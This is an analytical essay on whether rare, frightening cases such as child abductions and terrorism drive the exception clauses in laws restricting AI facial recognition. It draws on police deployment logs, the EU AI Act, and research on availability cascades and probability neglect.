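# How vivid rare threats shape the exceptions written into AI regulation

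## Exception clauses, base rates and vivid threats

Laws that restrict surveillance by artificial intelligence (AI) usually include an exception clause, a provision that permits, for stated purposes, something the law otherwise forbids or restricts. For example, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans police from using facial recognition to identify passers-by in public places, but lets member states allow it for a few purposes, including searching for abduction victims and preventing terrorist attacks.

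People who defend such clauses often cite child abductions and terrorist attacks, which are dreadful but rare. The evidence on whether cases like these lead to the exceptions, and whether they resemble the situations in which police later use them, is scattered across psychology, studies of legislatures, drafting papers, crime counts and police logs. There is a similar argument in the AI industry, where companies limit what customers may do with their models and other people press them to relax those limits for emergencies.

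### What an exception has to fix

Suppose a city council passes a one-sentence law that bans police from scanning crowds to identify people, except to find abducted children. The exception specifies only a purpose. A workable exception also needs a threshold (how serious the situation must be, and how strong the evidence) and a procedure (who gives permission, when, for how long, and what record they keep).

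Even the purpose is not fully defined. Local criminal law determines whether a father who keeps his daughter two days past the end of a custody visit has abducted her. Police might also prefer to search for the abductor's face, and the council has not settled whether that counts as finding the child.

The missing threshold probably matters more. Under the council's law, a parent's call twenty minutes after losing sight of a child in a shop might be enough, and so might a tip, months into a search, that the child had once been in the city. The council also set no procedure, so the officer who wants the scan decides whether the case is good enough. In England and Wales, where police already scan crowds, a designated officer, usually a superintendent or above, must authorise each use, according to the College of Policing's official guidance, *Terminology* (2022). The EU's terms are tighter.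 Each use must be "strictly necessary", in the words of the European Commission's *Recital 33*, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand except in emergencies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The thought of an abducted child is a powerful argument for having some exception, and so for its purpose. But it doesn't help decide how much evidence police should need or who should check it, and those choices strongly affect how often police can use the power.

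Legal philosophers disagree about what an exception is. *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (Finkelstein, 2000) argues that a true exception stands outside the rule it qualifies. On a door sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel", the words after "unless" are part of the rule, while a doctor who runs in to treat a heart attack relies on an exception. Lawmakers use the word more loosely, and most exceptions in AI laws are of the "unless" kind. Frederick Schauer, whose view Finkelstein reports and rejects, holds that adding an exception is the same as changing the rule. His view is a good way to think about written clauses, whether or not it is right as philosophy. A total ban on facial recognition leaves police with no reason to buy cameras, train operators or compile lists of faces for it. A ban "except to find abducted children" gives them a reason, and once they have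 the equipment, the next exception is easier to use.

But the clause also protects people. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses an old legal maxim that one can infer a rule from its exceptions. By naming abducted children, the council has implied that scanning a crowd for shoplifters remains illegal.

### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition compares people's faces, as they pass, with a watchlist of wanted faces. The AI Act's term for this is "real-time remote biometric identification". Police normally draw the watchlist from a much larger store of images.

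A camera captures video of a street or station entrance, and software picks out each face that is close and clear enough to use. The software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers representing its features. It then compares that template with those of everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score is above a threshold the police set, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. If the police lower the threshold, they find more of the people on the list but also get more mistaken matches.

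Everyone who passes goes through the first three steps, because the system can only rule out a face by comparing it with the watchlist. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log kept by the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, records a deployment outside Tottenham Court Road station on 23 April 2026. Officers ran the system for six and a half hours with 17,905 faces on the watchlist. The force estimates that the cameras saw 55,970 faces, which makes about a billion pairings of a passing face with a listed one. The system generated 14 alerts. Officers classed none of them as false and made three arrests.

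If the council's law had been in force there, the watchlist might have held only one child, but the cameras would still have scanned all 55,970 faces. A purpose such as finding abducted children limits whose face police may search for, but not whose face they scan. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* guidance also warns that children up to the age of 13 are harder to recognise and tell apart, so a young child's picture on the watchlist may lead to more mistaken matches with other children.

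A false alert is a match the system reports for someone who is not on the watchlist. Officers can often reject one by looking at the screen, but sometimes they discover the mistake only after stopping the person. According to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a note by the law firm CMS, the London system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Police stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Thompson and the director of a civil liberties group challenged the force's policy in court and lost in April 2026.

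False facial recognition alerts look very rare when divided by the number of faces scanned, but fairly common when divided by the number of alerts. Police in England and Wales divide by faces scanned, and the London force reported a rate of 0.0003% from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force's log for 9 January 2026 in Croydon, south London, records 7,720 faces and nine alerts, one of them false. That is 0.01% of the faces and one in nine of the alerts. A shopper who wonders how likely the system is to pick them out by mistake needs the rate per face, while an officer deciding whether to stop somebody after an alert needs the rate per alert.

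### Base rates

A base rate is how often something occurs in a defined population and period. Someone with a cough in a British winter is far more likely to have a cold than tuberculosis, because so many more people there have colds. A cold is therefore the right first guess until a doctor learns more about the patient, except on a tuberculosis ward, where the population is different.

Surveillance makes it easy to confuse base rates from different populations. One base rate is the number of abductions among a country's children in a year. Another is the share of abducted children among the people who walk past a particular camera on a particular day, which is much smaller, even in a year with many abductions. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, tried facial recognition at busy London stations and scanned over 330,000 faces. They got no correct alerts and one false one,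 according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), an account of the trial by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The most likely explanation is that very few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, but the figures alone cannot rule out that some did and the system missed them.

### Two ways of misjudging a rare threat

People seldom know the base rate, so they often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It is reasonable because common things tend to be easy to recall, but recent and striking things are easy to recall too. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that the proportion of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as the memory fades, even though the risk has not fallen. Lawmakers who rely on the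 same shortcut may put heavy controls on small risks that everyone remembers and hardly any on large risks that nobody pictures.

Probability neglect is a different failing, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how unlikely it is. After a plane crash, some people take the train even though they admit that the risk of flying is tiny. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, mention children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare incidents with razor blades. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein applied the idea to terrorism, which people often fear far more than statistically larger everyday risks. He argues that large differences in probability often affect what people do, but that when strong emotions are involved, they have much less effect than standard theories of rational choice predict.

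A published count might correct the mistake of someone who thinks child abductions are common because a recent one was all over the news, but more statistics may not do much to persuade someone who already knows the count and thinks it is beside the point.

Sunstein worried mainly that fear would produce too much regulation of small hazards. With surveillance, fear creates pressure to weaken regulation, since people who want protection from a kidnapper or a bomber are asking legislators to loosen a rule that restrains the police. But if a harm is grave enough, it may justify a burdensome precaution even when it is unlikely, so showing that lawmakers had a rare case in mind does not show that they made an error.

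### Three questions, and what could answer them

The suspicion that rare, frightening cases distort AI law raises three separate questions, and the answer to any one of them can be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

*Do vivid cases cause exceptions?* A case can be used to justify a clause without having caused it. A police force that wants facial recognition to catch thieves, for example, has good reason to talk about abducted children. The test is whether legislators would have written the clause, or written it as broadly, without such a case in mind. Theory can predict when the effect should appear and when other forces should cancel it, but it cannot measure the effect. Experiments can, because the experimenter changes how dreadful an outcome is and holds everything else fixed. However, their subjects are individuals answering questions, whereas a legislature has committees,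 lobbyists and months to cool down. Studies that compare legislatures after a rare event with similar ones that had no such event give better evidence of cause and effect in real lawmaking. Drafting records show when a clause entered a text and who asked for it, but politicians do not write down all their reasons. Reports of a single event, such as a change in police rules soon after an attack, show the order in which things happened but not whether the change would have happened anyway.

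To judge whether those cases are typical of how police use the exceptions, we can compare official counts of the threat with records of how often police invoked the power and for what. If police used a clause only for abducted children, the number of uses would roughly follow the number of abductions, though a single search might need many cameras over many days. Thousands of uses a year against a handful of abductions would mean that police were mostly using the clause for something else. But the records may not show whom police were looking for. The London log gives the place, duration, watchlist size and arrests for each use of the cameras, but from January to early September 2026 the force labelled every use either "Crime Hotspot" or "Event PSO", and neither label identifies whom officers were seeking. London's police also work under their own policy rather than a ban with exceptions,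 so their log is good evidence of what police do with broad permission but only indirect evidence of what they would do with a narrow clause.

Exceptions tied to how often a threat occurs could reasonably be called better if police could still act when the threat occurs and scanned fewer people the rest of the time. Probability already has some place in the law, since the Future of Privacy Forum lists the likelihood of the harm among the factors that limit the EU exceptions. But that likelihood is judged for the particular situation police face. Legislators can look up a base rate beforehand, so it could guide how broadly they write the clause or when they have to review it. Official counts and records of use can help show whether such a clause would have covered the real emergencies of past years. How police and legislators would behave under it is harder to know, and the nearest evidence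 is experience with comparable rules in other fields.

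## Theories of why vivid cases distort rules, and why they may not

After a child is abducted, thousands of people may hear about the case, talk about it and write to their representatives, and their response can shape a law. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how such talk can lead a whole society to a belief that hardly anyone has checked. In what they called an availability cascade, public talk about a risk makes it seem more likely, which leads to more talk and more pressure on the government to act.

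### How talk about a risk feeds itself

Suppose a child disappears from a railway station and a few residents say that kidnappers are working in the town. People with no information of their own take those opinions as evidence and repeat them. A retired detective knows that such kidnappings hardly ever happen, but he says nothing because he doesn't want to sound callous. The next person to join the conversation hears a lot of alarm and no disagreement. Stories of kidnappers come easily to her mind, so she concludes that kidnapping is common.

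Sincere belief and concern for reputation strengthen each other here. The detective's silence makes the believers more confident, and their confidence makes it riskier for him to speak. Kuran and Sunstein don't think either side is irrational. Nearly everyone cares what the neighbours think, and it is sensible to learn from other people when you know little, although twenty people's opinions may all come from one rumour.

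Kuran and Sunstein call people who start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". They may be officials, journalists, companies or campaigners, and their motives may be selfish or public-spirited. A police force that brought up a kidnapping whenever legislators debated a ban on facial recognition would be an example.

The article's fullest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read frightening stories in the local paper and began going door to door with a petition. Her group later decided to take a child's and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. People who questioned the alarming health studies risked fierce criticism. The governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense, and in 1980 Congress passed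 the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion on hazardous waste sites over five years. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that the site ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

However, the US Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a waste law before the 1978 stories about Love Canal appeared. Kuran and Sunstein say the publicity was crucial to the law's passage, which is a claim more about whether and when Congress acted than about what it wrote. A kidnapping could similarly help pass an exception clause that police had wanted for years. Love Canal is also a single, very memorable case. Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they are exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic, and one example isn't enough to establish how often cascades determine laws.

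A cascade does not have to push towards more police power. The wrongful stop of someone like Shaun Thompson, whom the London system matched to his brother, could start one in favour of a ban. A cascade may also spread a true belief, and Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

### When people know the odds and ignore them

A cascade gives people a false idea of how common a danger is, but probability neglect can affect the law even if everybody knows the correct odds. To distinguish neglect from caution, Sunstein considers someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. The average loss is only 90 cents, but a very cautious person might still pay. If the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss, caution no longer explains the choice, because a hundredfold change in the odds has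 made no difference to them.

Voters who focus on the outcome rather than its probability will demand action about as strongly when the odds are one in a million as when they are one in a thousand, and politicians respond with legislation. Experiments on individuals support the psychological part of this argument.

Sunstein also says the effect should weaken when people can see what they lose by ignoring probability. He cites a study that found frequent flyers would give up less money and time than other travellers to reduce a tiny risk of an air disaster. A traveller notices an hour in a security queue, but she may not notice a camera comparing her face with a watchlist. If Sunstein is right, voters should be even less sensitive to probability when they consider an exception for facial recognition than when they consider longer security checks.

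In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticise Sunstein's approach to risk, arguing that regulating a risk also endorses one of several contested cultural visions. On this view, a voter who insists that police must be free to look for a kidnapped child may be expressing what she thinks a decent state owes the family, and hasn't necessarily misjudged anything. This is a fair objection to treating every such voter as confused, but it doesn't settle how broad the exception should be.

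### Writing a rule with one case in view

*Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) is mainly about judges, who in common law systems make rules while deciding disputes. A judge who announces a rule has to picture all the later cases it will govern, but she is likely to treat the case in front of her, with real people waiting for an answer, as typical of the rest. Knowing about this danger may not protect her. Schauer cites research on anchoring, in which the first example someone considers pulls their later estimates towards it even after a warning.

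One of Schauer's examples is *Kumho Tire*, a 1999 case in which the US Supreme Court decided how judges should screen expert witnesses. The expert had testified that a defect caused a tyre to fail, although its owner had driven it bald and it had a history of poor repairs. Schauer thinks the Court produced a rule suited to bogus experts without serious data on how many experts are bogus.

Legislators can make the same mistake. Schauer mentions Megan's Law, the American legislation on telling communities about sex offenders, which is named after a murdered seven-year-old. He suspects legislators are less vulnerable than judges because they don't have to resolve the case on their minds. Rachlinski (2006), replying to him, says courts build law from the ground up, one dispute at a time, while legislatures build it from the top down.

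The city council that allowed scanning only to find abducted children may have been picturing a toddler taken by a stranger an hour earlier. Councillors with that case in mind would see no need for a time limit or a judge's approval, and they could easily forget that the exception also covers custody disputes and old disappearances.

Schauer's remark about rules that are nearly always right may be even more relevant to exceptions. A rule that gives the right result 99 percent of the time is usually a good rule, but people who see only the other 1 percent will want to change it. If a ban on face scanning stops police from using it to look for a kidnapped child, the failure is conspicuous. Newspapers don't report the ban's successes, such as fifty thousand people walking through a station without a computer checking their faces.

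Schauer's cases are only suggestive evidence. He says that he may have picked unrepresentative ones, and that they show the distortion can happen. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's account of the bias very persuasive but thinks his overall verdict on judge-made law may be too severe.

### Imagined cases and the ticking bomb

Councillors may have no actual child in mind. Schauer guesses that an imagined case distorts less than a real one because it lacks real parties and real facts, but he leaves this hypothesis for others to test. Imagined cases have their own weakness, though, because whoever tells the story chooses the facts.

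The best-known example comes from the debate about torture. Police are holding a man who planted a bomb that will soon kill thousands. Only he knows where it is, and he will reveal it in time if tortured. Many people agree that torture would be justified here. The person telling the story then concludes that the law shouldn't ban torture absolutely, and perhaps that it should authorise torture in such cases.

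The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Torture* (1978), did not deny that torture could be permissible in a case exactly like the ticking-bomb story. He objected to the story's assumptions that police have the right man, that he will talk promptly and truthfully, and that officials will torture only this once. Shue remarked that artificial cases make bad ethics, much as hard cases make bad law. In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the legal philosopher David Luban argued that real interrogators must weigh certain suffering against only a possibility of learning something useful. He also argued that a state that wants to be ready for the bomb has to train torturers and keep them in practice, so it ends up with an institution of torture rather than the single act in the story.

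The ticking-bomb argument breaks down when it is extended from one case to a general permission. A law can only authorise police to act when they believe there is a bomb, and sometimes they will be wrong. Leaving aside any absolute moral objection, the measure is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that officials have read the situation correctly and the measure will work, *B* is the good it does if so, and *C* is the harm it does either way. In the ticking-bomb story, *p* is 1, so we can't tell from it whether the measure is worthwhile when *p* is 0.1 or 0.0001.

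A story about facial recognition can mislead in the same way. The kidnapper is on his way to a particular station, police have a clear photograph, the camera catches his face, and an officer is standing nearby. Anyone who accepts the story accepts four uncertain claims at once. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be one in sixteen.

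But scanning a face is far less harmful than torture, so *C* is much smaller. If finding the child is worth a thousand times the harm of the scan, a chance slightly better than one in a thousand is enough to justify the scan. So the criticism of the ticking bomb doesn't show that an exception for abducted children is wrong, though it does show that a defender of one needs to estimate *p*, or at least require enough evidence to keep *p* from getting very small. Luban's point about institutions applies more directly, because even a narrow exception gives police a reason to buy the equipment.

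### Doubts that panic makes bad law

Many writers on terrorism think that fear reliably produces excessive laws. Ackerman (2004) described a cycle of attacks, panic and repressive legislation that could devastate civil liberties by 2050, even with only four or five attacks on the scale of September 11. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are the best-known opponents of this view. In *Accommodating emergencies* (2003), they distinguish the theory that frightened people support unwise policies from the theory that emergency powers accumulate because governments never fully give them back. They argue that both theories have conceptual and empirical problems, and that the second lacks a mechanism to explain why powers would rise but not fall. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they conclude that governments should have wide latitude in emergencies and that judges should not second-guess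 them.

Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, gives the most detailed version of the argument about legislatures. He accepts that fear and urgency push legislators to grant new powers, but argues that they also push the other way. A president who is desperate to sign a bill this week has to accept conditions from legislators who can wait until next week. White House negotiators objected to a sunset clause in the 2001 Patriot Act, a provision that makes a power lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When the Senate leader Tom Daschle asked whether the president would veto the bill over the clause, the negotiators had to say no, and it stayed. Fear also works in both directions, since some people become more afraid of terrorists and others of the government. Within days of the September 11 attacks, more than 150 organisations had signed a statement defending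 civil liberties.

Vermeule cites cases in which governments got much less than they requested. The Bush administration wanted power to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without court review, and Congress allowed seven days with review. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair asked Parliament to raise the limit on detention without charge from 14 days to 90, and it approved 28.

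This is a good reply to the claim that frightened legislators grant whatever a government wants, but a weaker defence of what they did grant. The panic theory is about whether legislators granted more than they would have granted calmly, which nobody can observe. The 28-day limit is not very reassuring either. David Winnick, who proposed it, explained that he had doubled the existing limit, and the government had been unable to name a case in which 14 days had been too short and nothing less than 90 would have been enough. Parliament doubled the limit without evidence for 28 days or any other number. Vermeule himself calls the choice arbitrary and admits that we know too little to compare the strength of the opposing forces. Three statutes can't establish that those forces balance on average.

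Exception clauses also differ from his cases because legislators often write them with a future emergency in mind, rather than during one. There may be no impatient president to bargain with and no alarmed coalition of civil liberties groups.

### When a rare case should change the law

Vermeule assumes that sensible legislators would grant some new powers after an attack, because the attack gives them information about the risk. How much they should revise their estimate depends on what they believed before. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that a type of attack has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and a 10% chance that the probability is 1 in 10. If an attack then happens within a year, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) raises that 10% to about 53%. Their overall estimate of the risk for the following year triples, from about 2%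 to about 6%, without any mistake on their part.

If police have counted hundreds of cases of a crime every year for decades, even a terrible new case should barely change estimates of how common it is. So a horrifying abduction is usually poor evidence about how common abductions are, while the first attack of a new type can be very good evidence about how common such attacks are. Either kind of case might also reveal a gap in the law, such as a ban that stopped police from using a tool that would have worked. That would be a reason to reconsider the ban even if the threat is no more common than people believed.

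Vivid cases can also correct complacency. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, notes that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of times when things did go wrong. Posner, in *Emergencies and political change*, adds that emergencies can free a government from a stuck status quo.

The size of the harm also matters, because in the formula above a large enough *B* makes up for a small *p*. Sunstein's criticism of probability neglect also assumes that the probability can be estimated. When it can't, he thinks people might do well to focus on the worst case and follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Vermeule quotes an insurance executive who could model what a bomb of a given size would do to a particular building, but not the likelihood that anyone would set one off. This argument is a serious one for terrorism but weaker for child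 abduction, which police can count. Maximin doesn't automatically favour an exception, because the worst outcomes of allowing mass scanning include a future government using it against its opponents.

Rarity can count in favour of an exception. If police could scan crowds only during a genuine abduction, and abductions were rare, they would seldom scan anyone. Rarity is a problem when police can use the exception on weak evidence, or when the exception leads them to keep the cameras running in case something happens.

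Finally, Sunstein argues that public fear is itself harmful and can lead to other harms, so government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits outweigh the costs. A clause that reassured parents might be worth having for that reason alone. However, a narrow clause could reassure parents as long as they knew about it, so this argument gives no reason to make the clause broad. Acting on the argument would also reward officials who frighten people first and reassure them afterwards.

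### Explanations that need no bias

These arguments all concern how people judge risks. Officials' incentives might also lead them to write exceptions, even if every official judged the risks perfectly.

If police can't search for a kidnapped child and the child dies, reporters will ask who took the power away. If police have the power and scan a million people without finding anyone, hardly any of those people will complain. An official who cares about blame will therefore prefer an exception to a total ban, and a broad exception to a narrow one. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe a related tendency, action bias, which they say is especially likely when officials can earn credit for responding to a risk. The incentive to write broad exceptions is stronger if voters neglect probability, but it exists even if they don't, because they see the child's death but not the scans.

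In Vermeule's account, the president would receive most of the blame after a second attack, while each member of Congress would bear a small fraction. If blame explains exception clauses, the demand for them should come mostly from presidents, ministers and police chiefs, and individual legislators should be freer to resist.

The other explanation is that legislators accept an exception to get a ban passed. Suppose 40% of legislators want a total ban on live facial recognition, 35% want no ban, and 25% want a ban with exceptions. If everyone at the extremes prefers the compromise to the opposite extreme, the ban with exceptions beats the total ban by 60 to 40 and beats having no ban by 65 to 35. It can win without anyone misjudging anything. Vermeule suspects that the 28-day limit on detention was such a compromise.

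Bargaining also affects how broad the exceptions are. In the standard theory, the more impatient side gives up more. The Patriot Act's supporters were in a hurry, so its critics obtained a sunset clause. If a ban's supporters are the ones in a hurry, for instance before an election, they should concede wider exceptions. The EU's ban, which the Parliament voted on before bargaining with national governments, is an obvious case to check. Negotiators who want broad police powers would probably mention abducted children early, since their opponents would find that exception hardest to refuse.

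### What each theory predicts

| Explanation | When the clause should appear | What it should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Availability cascade | Soon after a heavily reported event, with little interest before it | It names the threat in the news, and similar places without the event have no such clause |
| Probability neglect | At any time, since an imagined horror is enough | It lists dreadful harms and requires little evidence that one is likely |
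| One case taken as typical | Whenever a particular case, real or imagined, dominates the discussion | It fits that case well and covers very different ones without adjusting the safeguards |
| Reasonable response to risk | After an event that reveals something new, or after a study of past cases | Its breadth matches the evidence, and legislators revise it when the evidence changes |
| Blame avoidance | When a ban would make particular officials answerable for a failure | Officials who would take the blame ask for it, and it gives police plenty of discretion |
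| Price of a ban | Late in negotiations, near a deadline or a close vote | Its terms fall between the opening positions, and it may include unremarkable crimes that nobody used to argue for it |

A clause that allows police to search for abducted children fits all of these theories, so its wording won't settle much. Its timing is more informative. If interior ministries were already asking for the power years before the kidnapping that supposedly inspired it, a cascade can explain at most why the clause passed when it did. The safeguards also help distinguish the theories. Legislators who reasoned from the size and likelihood of the harm would have had to consider how much evidence police should need. A clause that lists terrible crimes but sets no evidence threshold suggests that legislators didn't consider this, or that someone bargained the threshold away.

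## Experiments on how people judge rare and dreadful threats

Most experiments on availability and probability neglect assign people to groups at random. If people who read a gruesome description of a cancer offer to pay more to avoid it than people who read a plain one, the description caused the difference, because chance alone decided who read which. Some studies of terrorism provide weaker evidence of cause because they compare people who already held different beliefs. The experiments also can't show why a legislature wrote a clause, because they record only what volunteers say in a few minutes about mostly imaginary events.

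### What comes easily to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the experiments that introduced the availability heuristic. In one, people listened to a list of 39 names and then judged whether it had contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who made the comparison, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down the names instead, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others.

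In another experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, was more common as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought first place was more common for most of them. It is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words that have K in third place.

Availability can distort a judgment without fear, as it does when people misjudge how often a consonant appears in different positions in words. A kidnapped child whose photograph was widely published in newspapers is easier to recall than a child who wandered off and was home by dinner, just as famous names on a list are easier to recall than obscure ones.

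Naming a particular danger can have a similar effect. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) cites a 1993 experiment in which people would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause, even though the second policy includes the first. In *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (2005), Viscusi and Zeckhauser found something similar when they asked Harvard and Wharton students to estimate American deaths from foreign terrorists over the next twelve months. Some students estimated deaths from attacks on airplanes and others deaths from attacks of every kind, and the median answer was 100 for both. The median worst case, which students were supposed to give one chance in twenty, was 3,000 deaths, the same as the September 11 toll that the questionnaire had just mentioned.

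If legislators respond in the same way, they could value an exception for "terrorism" more than one for "serious violent crime", even if the second covered every case the first did.

People closer to an attack also tend to give higher risk estimates, though this is harder to interpret. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, surveyed 973 Americans in November 2001. People's judgments of terrorism risks were related to whether they were within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, but their judgments of routine risks, such as other violent crime, were not. Availability predicts that pattern, but so does a reasonable belief that terrorists, having just attacked New York, might do so again.

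### The price of avoiding a shock

Much of the evidence for probability neglect comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked some people to imagine an experiment that carried a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one that carried a chance of a $20 penalty. People then stated how much they would pay to avoid it. These were the median answers:

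| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful shock | $7 | $10 |

The price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half, although the shock had become 99 times as likely, while the price of avoiding the penalty rose eighteenfold. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, and even a very cautious person would struggle to justify $7. Sunstein and Zeckhauser take the result to suggest that a dreaded scenario can override, or at least reduce, the importance of large differences in probability.

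Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react sharply when it goes from impossible to possible or from likely to certain, but not much to changes in between. A 1% chance is therefore enough to cause most of the dread. If people think about kidnapping this way, they would support an exception mostly because kidnapping happens at all, and learning how often it happens would change their support little.

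The same paper reported a second experiment, on a pleasant outcome, in which 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% preferred the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat the work and lists it as failed. With 7,218 participants, 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result.

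That replication tested the kisses but not the shocks, and other work on shocks has had mixed results. In one later experiment, people demanded the same price for accepting a shock whether the chance was 1% or 100%. In another, people chose between lotteries over painful shocks and, as in gambles over money, gave small chances too much weight but didn't ignore the odds. The claim that probability stops mattering when an outcome is frightening is probably too strong. There is better evidence that it matters much less than it should.

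A rival explanation doesn't involve fear. *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), by McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, points out that a sum of money is already a number, so people can roughly multiply it by a probability. A shock isn't a number, and people may not know how to combine it with "1%". McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther describe an experiment on chemical plants that fits this view. People couldn't distinguish the safety of a plant with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from that of a plant with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and they had no sense of whether either number was large.

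If that is the problem, publishing the base rate of child abduction might help after all, as long as it appears alongside the risk of a child drowning or dying on the road.

### Two descriptions of the same cancer

The shock experiment compares two different outcomes, so something other than emotion might explain the gap. Sunstein avoided this problem by describing the same outcome in different ways. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water and so eliminate a small risk of dying of cancer. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Some read only that the cancer was fatal, while others read that the death would be gruesome and intensely painful.

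A tenfold increase in risk did not raise the price when the description was vivid, and raised it by much less than tenfold when the description was plain. The students weren't very good at using the probability in either case, and the vivid wording made them worse.

According to *Fear Itself*, a Reason magazine article about this research, students who read the vivid description said they would pay $210 to avoid the one-in-a-million risk. A million such people would pay $210 million to prevent one expected case of cancer. That is about twice the $100 million per case that the article cites as the average cost of cleaning up most sites under Superfund, the American programme that followed the alarm over Love Canal. A very expensive programme can therefore roughly match what people say they would pay.

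However, the payments were hypothetical. Everyone faces many one-in-a-million risks, and a student who actually paid $210 to remove each one would soon run out of money.

### Blame

People don't approve of probability neglect when asked about it in the abstract. McGraw and colleagues asked 60 undergraduates how the US Department of Homeland Security should choose which attacks to spend money preventing. The most popular answer, chosen by 55%, was to balance how likely an attack was against how bad it would be. Nobody chose to focus on the attacks the public would find most upsetting.

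The researchers then had 111 Princeton students rate, from 0 to 6, how much they would blame the government for failing to stop particular attacks on places such as the Brooklyn Bridge. At the end of an hour of unrelated questionnaires, the same students rated, from 0 to 10, how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack. They blamed the government more for a hijacked airplane (3.50) than for a truck bomb (2.90), even though they thought the truck bomb more likely (4.70 against 3.69). Overall, blame and likelihood were almost uncorrelated.

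The next experiment surveyed 323 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose work involves weighing outcomes by their probability. Half rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and the other half rated how likely each attack was. All of them then stated how much budget priority each attack deserved. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between an analyst's blame ratings and budget priorities was 0.63, compared with 0.23 between likelihood ratings and budget priorities. The results were much the same for analysts with ten or more years of experience.

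In a third experiment, with 115 adults, budget priorities and blame both correlated closely with the severity of the attack (0.94 and 0.91). Once the researchers controlled for severity, most of the relationship between blame and budgets disappeared. People seem to want to prevent the worst attacks and also to blame governments most for them, which may be a simpler explanation than experts spending money to avoid blame.

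It is also unclear whether the budgets were irrational. Suppose a nuclear device would kill 100,000 people and a truck bomb 100. If both are equally hard to prevent, the nuclear attack should get more money unless it is over a thousand times less likely. The attacks in this experiment ranged from a cyber attack to a nuclear explosion, and a seven-point scale cannot record differences that large. Someone who correctly weighted severity by likelihood could still set priorities that bore little relation to their likelihood ratings. Exceptions for facial recognition are a better test of neglect because the harm in each abduction is roughly similar, while the chance that police will prevent it varies.

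The fourth experiment tested whether telling people how likely attacks were would improve their judgments. About half of the 180 adults saw a likelihood ranking with each of twelve attacks. The rankings were attributed to risk experts but actually came from 20 members of the public. People who saw them gave higher budget priority to likelier attacks, with a correlation of 0.67, while the priorities of those who didn't were unrelated to likelihood. Blame was unrelated to likelihood in both groups.

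This is the most useful result for anyone who hopes better statistics would lead to better exceptions, but it is fragile. Each group had only about 18 people, and the change in budgets was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient. The finding that blame did not change, however, agrees with a good deal of other research. Mock jurors, for example, are much more likely to call a railway accident foreseeable when they know it happened. After September 11, President Bush and his national security adviser both stressed that nobody could have predicted such an attack, and McGraw and colleagues doubt that such appeals do much to reduce blame.

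A legislator might therefore use crime counts to persuade voters that a broad exception isn't worth having. If a child were then kidnapped and killed, the same voters might blame the legislator as much as if they had never seen the counts. That supports the theory that officials write exceptions to avoid blame, although the people in these experiments most like policy makers were decision analysts, who don't have to face voters.

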